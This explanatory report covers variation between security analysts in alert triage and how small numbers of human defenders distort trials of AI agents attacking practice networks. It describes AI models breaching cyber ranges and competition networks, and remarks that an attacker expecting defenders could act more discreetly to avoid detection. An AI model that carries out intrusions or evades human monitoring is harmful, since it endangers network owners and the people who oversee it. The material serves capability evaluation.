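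Slow analysts can avoid much of the delay by starting with the most severe alerts. The testbed in Cole's study colour-coded alerts by severity, and both attacks were in the top two of its five levels. A slow analyst who started with those levels could have found the attacks well before finishing the queue. This works only if the software rates the attack as severe.

A slow analyst can also spend less time on each alert. In the example, the analyst who takes 56 seconds per alert would have to take 40 to keep up. If analysts spend all their time on an alert gathering equally useful evidence, this would lower a d′ of 1.50 to 1.27. With a neutral threshold, the hit rate would fall from 77% to 74% and the false-alarm rate would rise from 23% to 26%. Avoiding a 24-minute delay is probably worth that loss of accuracy.

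## Do working security teams show the same differences?

Working analysts probably differ in accuracy, but no published study appears to give hit rates and false-alarm rates for individual analysts on the job. The best field study found that five junior analysts with the same training investigated alerts in very different ways, but it did not report how often each was right. In a trial with professionals, the average analyst made about as many errors as the participants in the laboratory experiments. AI assistants can raise average accuracy, but it is unclear whether they make individual analysts more alike.

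### What a centre's own records leave out

A security operations centre usually knows which alerts each analyst escalated and whether they turned out to be real attacks, so it can calculate the analyst's precision. It can't calculate a hit rate, because a dismissed attack looks the same in the records as a dismissed harmless alert until somebody discovers the damage.

For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues worked with the nine-person security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which gave them unusually good access to such records. They sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

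| Cause of the alert | Meaning | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got into a system or caused damage | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | The software correctly detected what it was looking for, but the activity had a legitimate explanation | 49% |
| Unknown | Nobody could determine the cause with confidence | 24% |

The unknown alerts may include attacks that the team missed. Rechecking a random sample would hardly help, because 1,000 alerts drawn from the whole set would have only a 7% chance of including any from a known successful attack.

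Successful attacks were also too rare for comparing individual analysts. The 0.01% was 1,114 alerts, but these came from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one compromised database server. A test like Cry Wolf needs about 11 attacks per person to reach a reliability of 0.7. Even an analyst who judged every successful attack at this centre would have needed about four years to see 11.

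Analysts on different shifts see different alerts and work under different conditions. The first alert about the database server came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. Over the years, the team discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 a.m., when more people were at work, although more attacks began outside working hours. Comparing detection times could therefore make night staff look slow when detection takes longer because fewer people are working.

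Teamwork also hides individual errors. Two or more analysts investigated 65% of the 107 attacks for which the centre's reports name the investigators. If one analyst dismisses an alert and a colleague spots the attack an hour later, the records may not show the first analyst's mistake. Some misses are nobody's fault because network alerts could not have revealed the attack. This was true of four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, which were discovered through users or other channels.

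### Planting attacks in the alert stream

A centre can avoid most of these problems by planting attacks itself, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020), in *SAIBERSOC*, developed a method and free software for doing this:

1. Collect recordings of network traffic from each phase of an attack, such as scanning for weaknesses, breaking in and controlling the captured machine.
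2. Join the recordings into a complete attack and change the network addresses to fit the organisation.
3. Replay the attack into the traffic that the detection software monitors, at a time the analysts don't know. The software raises the same alerts as it would for a real attack, but no machine comes to harm.
4. Compare the analysts' reports with the known details of the attack.

The method works with any outcome measure, including time to detection. Rosso and colleagues measured whether people identified an attack and whether they then worked out how it had proceeded. To identify an attack, people had to name both the attacker's and the victim's network address.

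The researchers tested the method on 124 master's students, who formed 63 small groups, mostly pairs. After a short warm-up, the groups monitored recorded university traffic for 50 minutes, knowing that it would contain at least one attack. It contained two attacks, one that set off several high-priority alerts and another that set off only one. The researchers expected the attack with one alert to be harder to find, but 26 groups identified it and 22 identified the other.

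About half the groups used the detection software's default rules. For the rest, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules. These rules produced alerts about policy violations that didn't matter at this university. Of the groups with fewer rules, 55% identified the attack with one high-priority alert, compared with 28% of the groups with the default rules. A difference in software settings between two centres can therefore look like a difference in their analysts' skill.

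Rosso and colleagues published results for groups, not individuals. But their percentages show how many groups found neither attack, one or both, which can be compared with the numbers expected if all groups were equally good.

| Attacks identified | Groups | Expected if all groups were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23 | 24 |
| One | 32 | 30 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

The differences between groups look almost exactly like chance, and the noise correction used for Cry Wolf also shows no sign of real ones. But each group faced only two attacks, so this is a very weak test. The data would fit a between-group spread in hit rates of up to about 0.20, as wide as the spread between individuals in Cry Wolf. Because people worked in pairs, the groups should also have differed less than the individuals in them.

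The experiment gives no false-alarm rate either, because nobody counted the harmless incidents that the groups considered and rejected. Of the 162 incidents the groups reported, 114 were unrelated to the planted attacks. Groups could report up to five incidents, with no penalty for being wrong. Groups with fewer rules reported more incidents of every kind, so part of their advantage may have come from being more willing to report.

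### Five junior analysts at a commercial centre

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) used the SAIBERSOC software to observe five interns at a working centre. The interns had the same educational background, had completed the centre's two-week training and had worked there for about three months. The researchers took 178 harmless alerts from the centre's systems and generated another 22 alerts from ten planted attacks. Each intern investigated 80 alerts in four sessions while thinking aloud, and two interns independently investigated each alert.

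Kersten and colleagues could have used this design to measure hit rates, false-alarm rates and agreement between analysts, but they published none of these because they were studying how analysts investigate. The 88% agreement in their paper is between the two researchers who categorised the transcripts. Accuracy figures would have been rough because the nine or so attack alerts each intern saw came from only four attacks, and someone who has recognised an attack once should find its other alerts easier to recognise.

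The interns' methods differed widely. One consistently checked which rule had set off the alert and what it was meant to detect, while others often skipped this step because they thought they already knew the rule. Another went back and forth between activity logs and checks on suspicious addresses eight times in one investigation. The interns looked at the context of the affected machine in 97% of all 400 investigations, but at related alerts in only 48%.

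The interns' different habits could produce large differences in accuracy, even among people with the same training and experience, although two people can also reach the right answer by different routes. Kersten and colleagues cite their earlier evaluation of a fixed order of investigation: check that the alert is relevant, look at related alerts, examine the context, and then look for evidence of the attack. Following that order raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%. For an analyst who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, that would mean being right 86% of the time.

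Simple software can make these habits more uniform. In a second study, four other interns used a tool that displayed the recommended steps and fetched some of the information automatically. They looked at related alerts in all 20 of their investigations of attack alerts, whereas the first group had done so in half. They also took significantly fewer steps in these investigations. The researchers again didn't report whether the interns' decisions were right.

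### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about rules

Two analysts can disagree about an alert because they believe different things happened, or because they agree on what happened but have different standards for escalation.

Yang and colleagues found that the most persistent "attacker" in their data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the centre's automatic blocking. An analyst who didn't know about the scanner might escalate alerts that a better-informed colleague would dismiss. Their disagreement would be about a fact, so a short conversation would settle it.

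Disagreements about what counts as an attack can greatly change measured accuracy. An analyst who understood every alert in Yang and colleagues' data perfectly and escalated all attacks, successful or not, would make no errors at a centre that wants to hear about every attempt. The centre that Kersten and colleagues studied tells analysts to dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing machines. Under a broader rule that dismissed all failed attempts, the same analyst would have a false-alarm rate of 27% and a precision of about 0.03%. Software at the supercomputing centre blocked these attempts automatically, so analysts there didn't have to judge them one by one.

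Analysts' use of the term "false positive" can hide this kind of disagreement. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, and found that most of what practitioners call false positives are benign triggers, where the software was right about the activity but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. Whether a reason is good enough depends partly on policy. For example, one organisation may accept an outdated encryption key on a machine that is about to be retired, while another may not.

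A test can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking analysts what they think happened before asking whether they would escalate. If they give the same account but make different decisions, the centre needs a clearer rule. If their accounts differ, they may need training or better information about the network. Participants in Cry Wolf and in Cole's experiment gave only a classification, so anyone with an unusual idea of what counts as an attack would have looked inaccurate.

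Security engineers agreed 94.2% of the time on whether cases were attacks or harmless in *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 794 simulated cases for testing AI agents that investigate security incidents. Five engineers with three to eight years of experience labelled the cases, and a second engineer reviewed each label. The kappa was 0.87, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

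This probably overstates how often working analysts would agree. The reviewers may have seen the first engineer's label, and the engineers were preparing an answer key rather than working through a queue of alerts. Begimher and colleagues also report the same two figures, 94.2% and 0.87, for a different task, in which engineers scored reports written by an AI agent. The two tasks are unlikely to have produced identical results, so one pair of figures may be a mistake.

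### The human baseline in SIR-Bench

Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services compare their company's AI agent with human analysts. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks in SIR-Bench and rejected 73.4% of the harmless cases. They write that second-line analysts, who investigate what first-line analysts escalate, detect about 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alerts under time pressure.

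Begimher and colleagues cite only "SOC operational data" for these ranges. They don't say how many analysts or alerts the data cover, where the data come from, or how anyone knew which attacks the analysts had missed. No analysts worked through the 794 cases under the same conditions as the agent, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent detects attacks better than people do.

The ranges most likely describe a rough average. Begimher and colleagues combine detection and rejection into a single human score of 0.86, which is what the midpoints of the two ranges give. Individual scores also probably wouldn't fall within such a narrow range. Even if all analysts had a true hit rate of 87.5%, each would have to judge nearly 700 known attacks before 95% of them scored between 85% and 90%. The baseline therefore isn't evidence that experienced analysts are nearly all alike.

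It also describes analysts who are much less accurate than the engineers who labelled the cases. If two analysts at the midpoints of the ranges judged the SIR-Bench cases independently, they would agree on only about 72% of them. They would agree more often if they found the same cases difficult, but 94% agreement would still be surprising. Time pressure and incomplete information may explain part of the gap.

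*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides a better measurement of professionals. The trial tested Microsoft's AI agent for triaging reported emails and included 167 professional analysts, 52 of whom worked without the agent. Each person judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. The unaided analysts caught about 80% of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. In *Cry Wolf* and Cole's experiment, the average hit rates were 69–84% and the average false-alarm rates 23–32%, so these professionals were no more accurate on average than the laboratory participants, though their task was different. They also had an incentive to flag emails, because correctly judging a malicious email earned four points towards their pay and correctly judging a harmless one earned only one.

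Bono doesn't report how much individuals differed, and the trial's exclusion rules would have affected any such figure. Bono removed 13 people who scored below 40%, on the grounds that this was worse than guessing. If the score was percent correct, the rule would also have removed anyone who flagged every email, because that strategy gets only five of 25 right. Such a person would be extremely ready to escalate, but may still have been trying.

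Analysts with under a year of experience caught malicious emails at a rate 8 or 9 percentage points higher than the others. Bono attributes this to junior staff spending more of their working day on reported emails. They may also have flagged emails more readily, but Bono gives no false-alarm rates by experience to test this. Either way, years in the profession seem to be a poor predictor of who will do best at a particular triage task.

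### Does AI assistance make analysts more alike?

An AI assistant would narrow the spread if it helped weak analysts more than strong ones. The most direct evidence comes from two randomised trials that Microsoft ran on its own product, Copilot for Security. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, tested 149 people without security expertise and 147 security professionals on multiple-choice questions about two simulated attacks. These are average scores out of 15:

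| | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 7.15 | 9.67 | 2.52 |
| Professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 | 0.67 |
| Gap between the groups | 1.92 | 0.07 | |

Copilot almost eliminated the gap between the groups. But the task was to explain and respond to a known incident, not to decide which alerts were attacks. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions closely matched what Copilot could do. They think many novices without Copilot gave up and guessed or left questions blank, so some of the novices' gain may have come from having a reason to keep trying.

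Closing the gap between novices and professionals wouldn't make a team much more uniform, because professionals also differ from one another. The professionals' gain of 0.67 points had a p-value of 0.04. If that came from an ordinary comparison of two averages, individual professionals' scores had an SD of about 2 points, as large as the original gap between the groups. In a team of half novices and half professionals, with that SD in each half, closing the gap would reduce the team's SD only from about 2.2 to 2.0. Copilot may also have changed the spread within each group, but Edelman and colleagues don't report that spread.

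Studies of other jobs have compared how much AI helps weaker and stronger performers in the same profession. Edelman and colleagues cite a study of consultants in which AI raised the performance of the bottom half by 43% and the top half by 17%. They also cite a study of a conversational assistant that raised productivity by 14% on average, with the largest gains among novices and low-skilled workers. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent comparison for security analysts, though it would be reasonable to expect a similar pattern in alert triage. In the *ContextBuddy* experiment, non-experts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time with an AI assistant, but these averages don't show whether the weakest participants gained most or least.

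Bono's more recent trial shows that AI could also make analysts alike if they simply follow its advice. Bono made some of the agent's verdicts and explanations wrong, then compared analysts who saw the verdicts with analysts who didn't.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Flagged by analysts who saw the verdict | Flagged by unaided analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 83% |
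| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |

Analysts relied heavily on the agent when it cleared an email. If it was right, they raised far fewer false alarms, but if it was wrong, they missed 46% of the malicious emails instead of 17%. The agent's "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference.

Given the mix of emails in the trial, these figures imply a hit rate of about 81% with the agent and 82% without it, and false-alarm rates of 16% and 36%. So average sensitivity (d′) was about 1.9 with the agent and 1.3 without. An analyst who copied every verdict from the agent would have done better, with a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a d′ of about 2.5. If everyone did that, the differences between analysts would disappear. The 77% improvement in accuracy that Bono reports comes from a calculation in which the agent makes no mistakes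 and closes the emails it classifies as harmless without human review.

Analysts who follow the same advice are also likely to miss the same attacks, which makes a second opinion less useful. Two unaided analysts judging a malicious email independently would both miss it about 3% of the time, compared with about 21% if both had seen the agent wrongly clear it. A team whose members' scores vary less could therefore still be more likely to let a particular attack through.

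Practitioners also worry about missing attacks because they rely too much on large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations who had used these models. As interviewees delegated more work to the models, missed attacks replaced false alerts as their main concern. Most didn't want to use the models for core decisions such as detecting attacks.

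Analysts also differ in how much they use AI. Of the seven analysts whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, three used language models about once a month, one used them weekly and three used them several times a week. Microsoft assigned the people in its trials to work with or without AI, but analysts can often choose whether to use it in their jobs. If the strongest analysts use AI the most, it could widen the differences within a team, even if it would help the weakest analysts most.

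## How can a few defenders change the result of an AI intrusion trial?

In an intrusion trial, an AI system attacks a practice network while defenders try to detect and stop it. Researchers run the trial to learn how capable the AI system is, but the result also depends on how good the defenders are. With only three or four defenders, one unusually sharp or slow person can noticeably change the average, and repeating the attack against the same people doesn't correct for this.

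Trials with defenders will probably become more common, because AI systems now solve many of the tests that have none. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave an AI agent a set of hacking challenges that people had struggled with in 2025, even with the help of chatbots. The agent solved each one in under an hour. They argue that future tests probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that such tests cost much more to build and depend on the defenders' skill.

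### What a trial measures

An intrusion trial takes place on a cyber range, an isolated network of virtual machines built for practice. Researchers give the AI system some initial access and a goal, such as taking control of a particular server. Defenders triage the alerts while the researchers record whether anyone detects the attack, how soon, and how far the AI gets.

Detection depends on how readily defenders flag alerts as well as on their ability. The ready and reluctant analysts described earlier had the same d′ of 1.5 but hit rates of 92% and 63%. If an intrusion raises three alerts and the analyst judges each one independently, the reluctant analyst misses all three about 5% of the time and the ready analyst about 0.05% of the time. The same AI system would therefore evade detection about a hundred times as often against the reluctant analyst.

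Time to detection can be measured only for attacks that a defender detects. A defender who notices only obvious attacks may therefore have a shorter average time than a colleague who also finds stealthy ones after a longer search.

Researchers can measure how far an attacker gets by dividing the attack into steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a range called The Last Ones, in which an attack on a company network takes 32 steps. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps completed on a fixed computing budget rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

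Nobody was defending that network, so the rise reflects the AI models alone. With defenders, the number of steps completed would also depend on how quickly the defenders worked. In the earlier example of a growing queue, an analyst who took 56 seconds per alert was 24 minutes behind after an hour. An attacker that completes a step every six minutes would get four steps further against that analyst than against one who keeps up.

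### Why more runs with the same people don't help

Suppose k defenders each face the AI system in r runs. The score in any run is the average score over all possible defenders, plus this defender's difference from that average, plus luck. Luck includes variation in the attack, because an AI model does not attack the same way every time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives averages over ten runs for its undefended ranges, along with the lowest and highest results.

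Averaging r runs with one defender divides the variance due to luck by r, but the defender is the same person in every run, so the variance due to the defender stays the same. Averaging over k defenders then divides both by k:

**variance of the average = σ²(defender)/k + σ²(run)/(kr)**

Here σ(defender) is the SD between people, and σ(run) is the SD of one person's results from run to run. Increasing r shrinks only the run term, so the variance can't fall below σ²(defender)/k.

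The table shows the effect for defenders with an average hit rate of 0.78 and a between-person spread of 0.18. Each run is scored on whether the defender escalates one attack alert, so σ²(run) is about 0.139. The standard error is the square root of the variance and measures how far the trial's average typically is from the true average.

| Defenders | Runs each | Total runs | Defender term | Run term | Standard error |
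|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.0081 | 0.0348 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.0081 | 0.0035 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.0081 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.0008 | 0.0035 | 0.07 |

Forty people with one run each give a more precise average than four people with 100 runs each, with a tenth as many runs.

Another way to express the problem is to ask how many independent runs would carry the same information. The answer depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between defenders:

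**equivalent independent runs = total runs ÷ [1 + (r − 1) × ICC]**

If four defenders share 40 runs equally and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, the runs provide about as much information as 11 independent runs (40 ÷ 3.7). Researchers who treated all 40 as independent would report a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be. Even with unlimited runs, four defenders could not provide more information than about 13 independent runs.

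The ICC of 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it in an intrusion trial. The example in the table has an ICC of 0.19, so 40 runs with four defenders give about as much information as 15 independent runs. The ICC depends on the outcome being measured as well as on the defenders. If each run scored a defender on many alerts instead of one, luck would matter less and the ICC would be higher.

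When defenders work together, k is the number of teams, not the number of people. If five analysts watch the same screens and discuss what they see, they produce one result per run. A trial with a single team has a k of 1, so its data can't show how different the result would have been with another team.

The defender term matters only when researchers want to generalise beyond the people they tested. If a company wants to know whether an AI system can get past its own three analysts, it can get a better answer by testing those three more times. Whether the result applies to analysts in general depends on how well those three represent other analysts.

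### How uncertain the average is

The next table gives 95% intervals for the average hit rate, assuming so many runs that only the defender term remains. The SD of 0.18 is roughly the between-person spread in the triage experiments, which had small samples that included many students. The SD of 0.06 is the upper estimate for professional airport screeners.

| Defenders | 95% interval if the SD is 0.18 | 95% interval if the SD is 0.06 |
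|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.45 | ±0.15 |
| 5 | ±0.22 | ±0.07 |
| 10 | ±0.13 | ±0.04 |
| 20 | ±0.08 | ±0.03 |

With three defenders, an average hit rate of 0.78 and an SD of 0.18, the interval runs from 0.33 to above 1, the maximum possible hit rate, so such a trial rules out very little.

The intervals for small groups are wide partly because researchers have to estimate the spread from the same few people. Three defenders can easily have similar scores by chance, so researchers use the t distribution, which widens the interval in case the real spread is much larger. If they already knew the SD was 0.18, the interval for three defenders would be ±0.20. The intervals also assume roughly normal scores, which is a poor assumption when many people score close to 1.

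The same problem affects comparisons between AI systems. Suppose two equally capable systems each face a different group of three defenders. With an SD of 0.18, the groups' average hit rates would typically differ by about 12 percentage points, even with unlimited runs. A reader could easily mistake that gap for progress in AI.

### How an average hides the risk of a missed intrusion

Two groups of defenders can have the same average hit rate but miss very different numbers of intrusions. Suppose a single defender handles each intrusion and judges each alert independently. In one group, everyone has a hit rate of 0.78. In the other, half have a hit rate of 0.60 and half 0.96, which also averages 0.78 but gives an SD of 0.18.

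| Alerts raised by the intrusion | Uniform group misses all of them | Split group misses all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

With three alerts, a weaker defender misses the whole intrusion 0.40³ = 6.4% of the time, while a stronger one almost never does. On average, the mixed group misses 3.2% of intrusions, nearly all of them missed by its weaker half. That is three times the uniform group's rate of 0.22³ = 1.1%.

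If defenders' miss rates are distributed symmetrically around an average m with standard deviation σ, the chance of missing three alerts is m³ + 3mσ². In this example m³ is 0.011 and 3mσ² is 0.021, so about two thirds of the risk comes from differences between defenders. An estimate based only on the average hit rate would leave that part out.

A small trial might not reveal the risk either. Suppose researchers recruit three people at random from the split group and run ten intrusions against each. One time in eight, all three are strong defenders, and the AI system will almost certainly never evade them. All three are weak defenders equally often, and the system then evades detection in about two of the 30 runs on average. Overall, about 44% of such trials would record no missed intrusions, although the true miss rate is about one in 31.

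If the only outcome is whether the defender missed the whole intrusion, luck plays a large part because such misses are rare. The ICC in this example is then 0.03, so 40 runs with four defenders give about as much information as 31 independent runs. Recruiting more defenders would help less than it does for hit rates, and the trial would also need many more runs.

#### When the alerts are not independent

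The calculation assumes that missing one alert doesn't make a defender more likely to miss the next. That often won't be true, because alerts from the same intrusion can resemble each other. For example, a defender who decides that a strange login belongs to a travelling colleague may dismiss every other alert from that account.

In the extreme case, a defender recognises either all three alerts or none. Both groups would then miss 22% of intrusions. The risk would be much higher than under full independence, but it would not depend on how much defenders differ. Real intrusions probably fall between these two cases.

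Looking at alerts together can also make an intrusion easier to detect, because three odd events on one machine may be convincing when none would be alone. This only helps defenders who connect the alerts, which the interns in Kersten and colleagues' study often didn't try to do. A defender's habits may therefore matter more in a trial than their hit rate on separate alerts would suggest.

### Five people against an automated attacker

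Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran a Swedish experiment to test automated defenders, reported in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. For comparison, they asked five people with experience of log analysis to do the same task. The attacker was Lore, an automated tool that is not a language model and uses machine learning and hand-written rules to choose from a list of possible actions.

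The practice network had 37 virtual machines and imitated an organisation that keeps track of maintenance, spare parts and salaries. Each session lasted two hours, about as long as Lore needed to reach its goals when nobody interfered. Defenders saw alerts on a dashboard and could respond only by shutting a machine down or cutting it off from other parts of the network. Simulated employees sent emails, opened files and set off false alerts.

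Defenders' scores combined damage from the attack with disruption from the defence. In each time step, for example, the payroll server added 7 points to the penalty if Lore controlled it, 5 if the defender had shut it down, and 2.5 if the defender had cut it off. A defender who reacted to every alert could therefore stop the attack and still score very badly.

Three people faced Lore in a "guided" setting, in which it took the fastest route to the payroll server and ignored machines that were not on the way. Two faced it in an "exploratory" setting, in which it chose targets more randomly and took over more machines. These are the average costs with simulated employees present, so lower numbers are better:

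| Defender | Exploratory setting | Guided setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule: respond to every apparent attack | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained program | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Trained program that practised with false and missing alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 (two people) | 2,956 (three people) |

In the exploratory setting, the two human participants clearly did better than no defender, with costs of 3,133 and 2,617. With only two people, the 95% interval for their mean cost is very wide, but its upper end is about 6,150, still far below the cost of doing nothing. Their advantage over the best program is less certain because that program's cost varied widely between sessions (SD 4,745).

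In the guided setting, it's impossible to tell whether people helped or did harm. The three participants had costs of 2,372, 3,497 and 2,999, compared with 2,883 for doing nothing. The 95% interval for their average runs from about 1,550 to 4,350, or roughly half to one and a half times the cost of doing nothing. Excluding the participant with the highest cost would bring the average down to 2,686, making people appear to help, while excluding the one with the lowest would bring it up to 3,248, making them appear to do harm.

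In the guided setting, people clearly beat the automated defenders, mainly because they caused less disruption. Even the best program received 5,812 penalty points. Disruption added an average of 815 points to people's totals, compared with 8,046 for the fixed rule. Attack damage was higher with people, at 2,141 points compared with 1,479 for the fixed rule. If the researchers had measured only how far the attacker got, the fixed rule would have beaten the people.

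The experiment can't show how much the participants differed in ability, because it has only one score for each person. In the guided setting, the three people's scores had an SD of 564. The SD was only 117 when nobody defended, so the attacker's own variation was small. But it was 929 for the fixed rule, which always responds to the same information in the same way. Small differences in timing or in the false alerts can evidently change the result a lot even when the defender stays the same, so the three people could have been equally good.

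We also can't learn much about people by comparing the two settings, because different people took part in each. The two groups' average costs were almost the same, although doing nothing cost nearly four times as much in the exploratory setting. People may be able to contain a wide-ranging attack about as well as a narrow one, or the two people in the exploratory setting may have been better defenders.

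Technical faults could have misled the researchers too. In some early sessions, a fault made Lore perform poorly, and the researchers thought the automated defenders were blocking it. They discovered the problem only by comparing these results with undefended sessions. After that, they began each day by running Lore without a defender to check that its attacks worked. Monitoring software was also mistakenly missing from the machine where Lore started, so no defender could see what happened there or remove Lore from the network completely.

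### Have people defended against language models yet?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial in which a language model attacks a network that people defend. AISI acknowledged in mid-2026 that its ranges, which are among the most prominent tests of AI hacking, lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

AISI has since added defensive tools to its ranges, but no human defenders. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

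*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had software that automatically protected individual machines, but no security operations centre, and that neither people nor AI responded to the attack. The results therefore show that these models can get through a fairly well-protected network when nobody is watching, but not whether an analyst would have noticed the attack.

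An analyst would have had plenty of time to notice the intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, long enough to span several shifts. The models also tried different techniques and built their own tools, which might have set off many alerts in a monitored network. But they had no reason to be discreet, and an attacker that expected defenders might have worked more quietly.

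Trials with human defenders are likely to stay small, partly because of the cost. The median attack run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, or about $11 an hour. An analyst paid more than that to watch the network for the whole run would cost more than the attack, and a trial with 20 analysts would need 20 times as many analyst hours. Some researchers avoid this expense by using language models as both attackers and defenders, as in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026).

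#### Competitions and exercises

Student competitions come closest to a trial with human defenders. At a US regional competition in March 2026, eight university teams and one team of AI agents defended identical networks for two days. The attackers were people, some of whom used AI agents. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) is one such attacker's account of building a group of agents from Anthropic's Claude models and choosing their targets and goals. The agents worked out some of the attacks themselves, including one that reached its target through a second machine.

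The competition didn't measure how well people detect an AI attacker, although eight teams would be a respectable number for a trial. Human and AI attackers worked on the same networks, and the leader of the attacking team sometimes asked for more or less pressure on particular teams, so a team could do badly because it drew more attacks. The overall scores also included keeping services running and completing business tasks, and student teams could use Claude themselves.

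qweary reports more than 30 successful findings on the first day with the agents, compared with between five and ten per event before. That is a striking increase, but it could partly reflect experience, easier access or a larger network. Four of the student attackers used the agents and four did not, and qweary thought the difference in output was immense. Nobody appears to have assigned the students to the two groups at random, though, and qweary built the tool. Four people on each side is also too few to separate the effect of the agents from differences between the attackers, who vary just as defenders do.

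Professional attackers used AI agents against student teams in that year's national competition as well. Lemon Blog's *AI And Humans Face Off In A Cybersecurity Showdown*, a secondhand account, describes an agent that detected newly installed software on a team's network, found its default password and broke in while the agent's operator was getting lunch. This suggests an AI agent can exploit a defender's mistake before anyone corrects it. The account doesn't show how often that happens or whether a different team would have stopped the agent.

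Larger exercises have begun to include AI attackers too. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, reports that AI joined the human attackers at the Russian exercise Standoff in October 2026. Defenders spent eight hours trying to work out who was behind the attacks and how dangerous the new opponent was. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reports that the NATO exercise, held in Estonia the following month, included AI agents in its training for offensive operations. These exercises put experienced people and AI agents on the same network, but the AI worked alongside human attackers in both, so a defender's success or failure can't be attributed to the AI alone.

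## How should a trial allow for differences between defenders?

Even when researchers can recruit only a few defenders, the most useful way to keep differences between them from distorting a trial is to have each one face both the AI system and a comparison attacker. Stable differences in skill then largely cancel out. If the budget is limited, adding defenders usually helps more than doing many runs with each one. Testing every defender beforehand shows how the group compares with other analysts. Researchers can also replace human defenders with AI systems, but the results then depend on which system they choose.

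### Using the same defenders against two attackers

Each defender faces both the attacker being tested and a comparison attacker, such as a human team, an older AI model or a scripted tool. The researchers then study the difference between that person's two scores. A defender who misses a lot of attacks will tend to miss them from both attackers, so this weakness has little effect on the difference. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* that it can match the precision of a trial with separate groups while using half as many participants, and often fewer.

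Skill cancels completely only if every defender's hit rate changes by the same amount from one attacker to the other. Let σ be the SD of defenders' true hit rates against each attacker, and ρ the correlation between their hit rates against the two. With k defenders and unlimited runs,

**variance of the average difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/k.**

When two equally capable attackers each faced a separate group of three defenders, and the SD among defenders was 0.18, the attackers' results typically differed by about 12 percentage points. The table shows the gap when the same three defenders face both attackers.

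| Correlation between hit rates against the two attackers | Typical gap between two equal attackers |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | none |
| 0.9 | 4 points |
| 0.7 | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 8 points |
| 0 | 12 points |

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for intrusion trials. It could be low if some defenders are good at noticing an AI system's rapid scanning while others are good at noticing a careful person with a stolen password.

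Hit rates can also make an attacker seem to affect some defenders more than others when it affects them all equally. Suppose the AI system's activity looks a little more normal than the comparison attacker's, weakening the evidence by 0.5 standard deviations for every defender. A defender who catches 96% of the comparison attacker's alerts will catch 89% of the AI system's, while one who catches 60% will catch 40%. If their false-alarm rates stay the same, d′ falls by 0.5 for both, so comparing d′ avoids this problem.

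Pairing takes twice as much of each defender's time and requires a second attacker. It may show that the AI system is harder to catch than a human team, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the average hit rate against the AI system.

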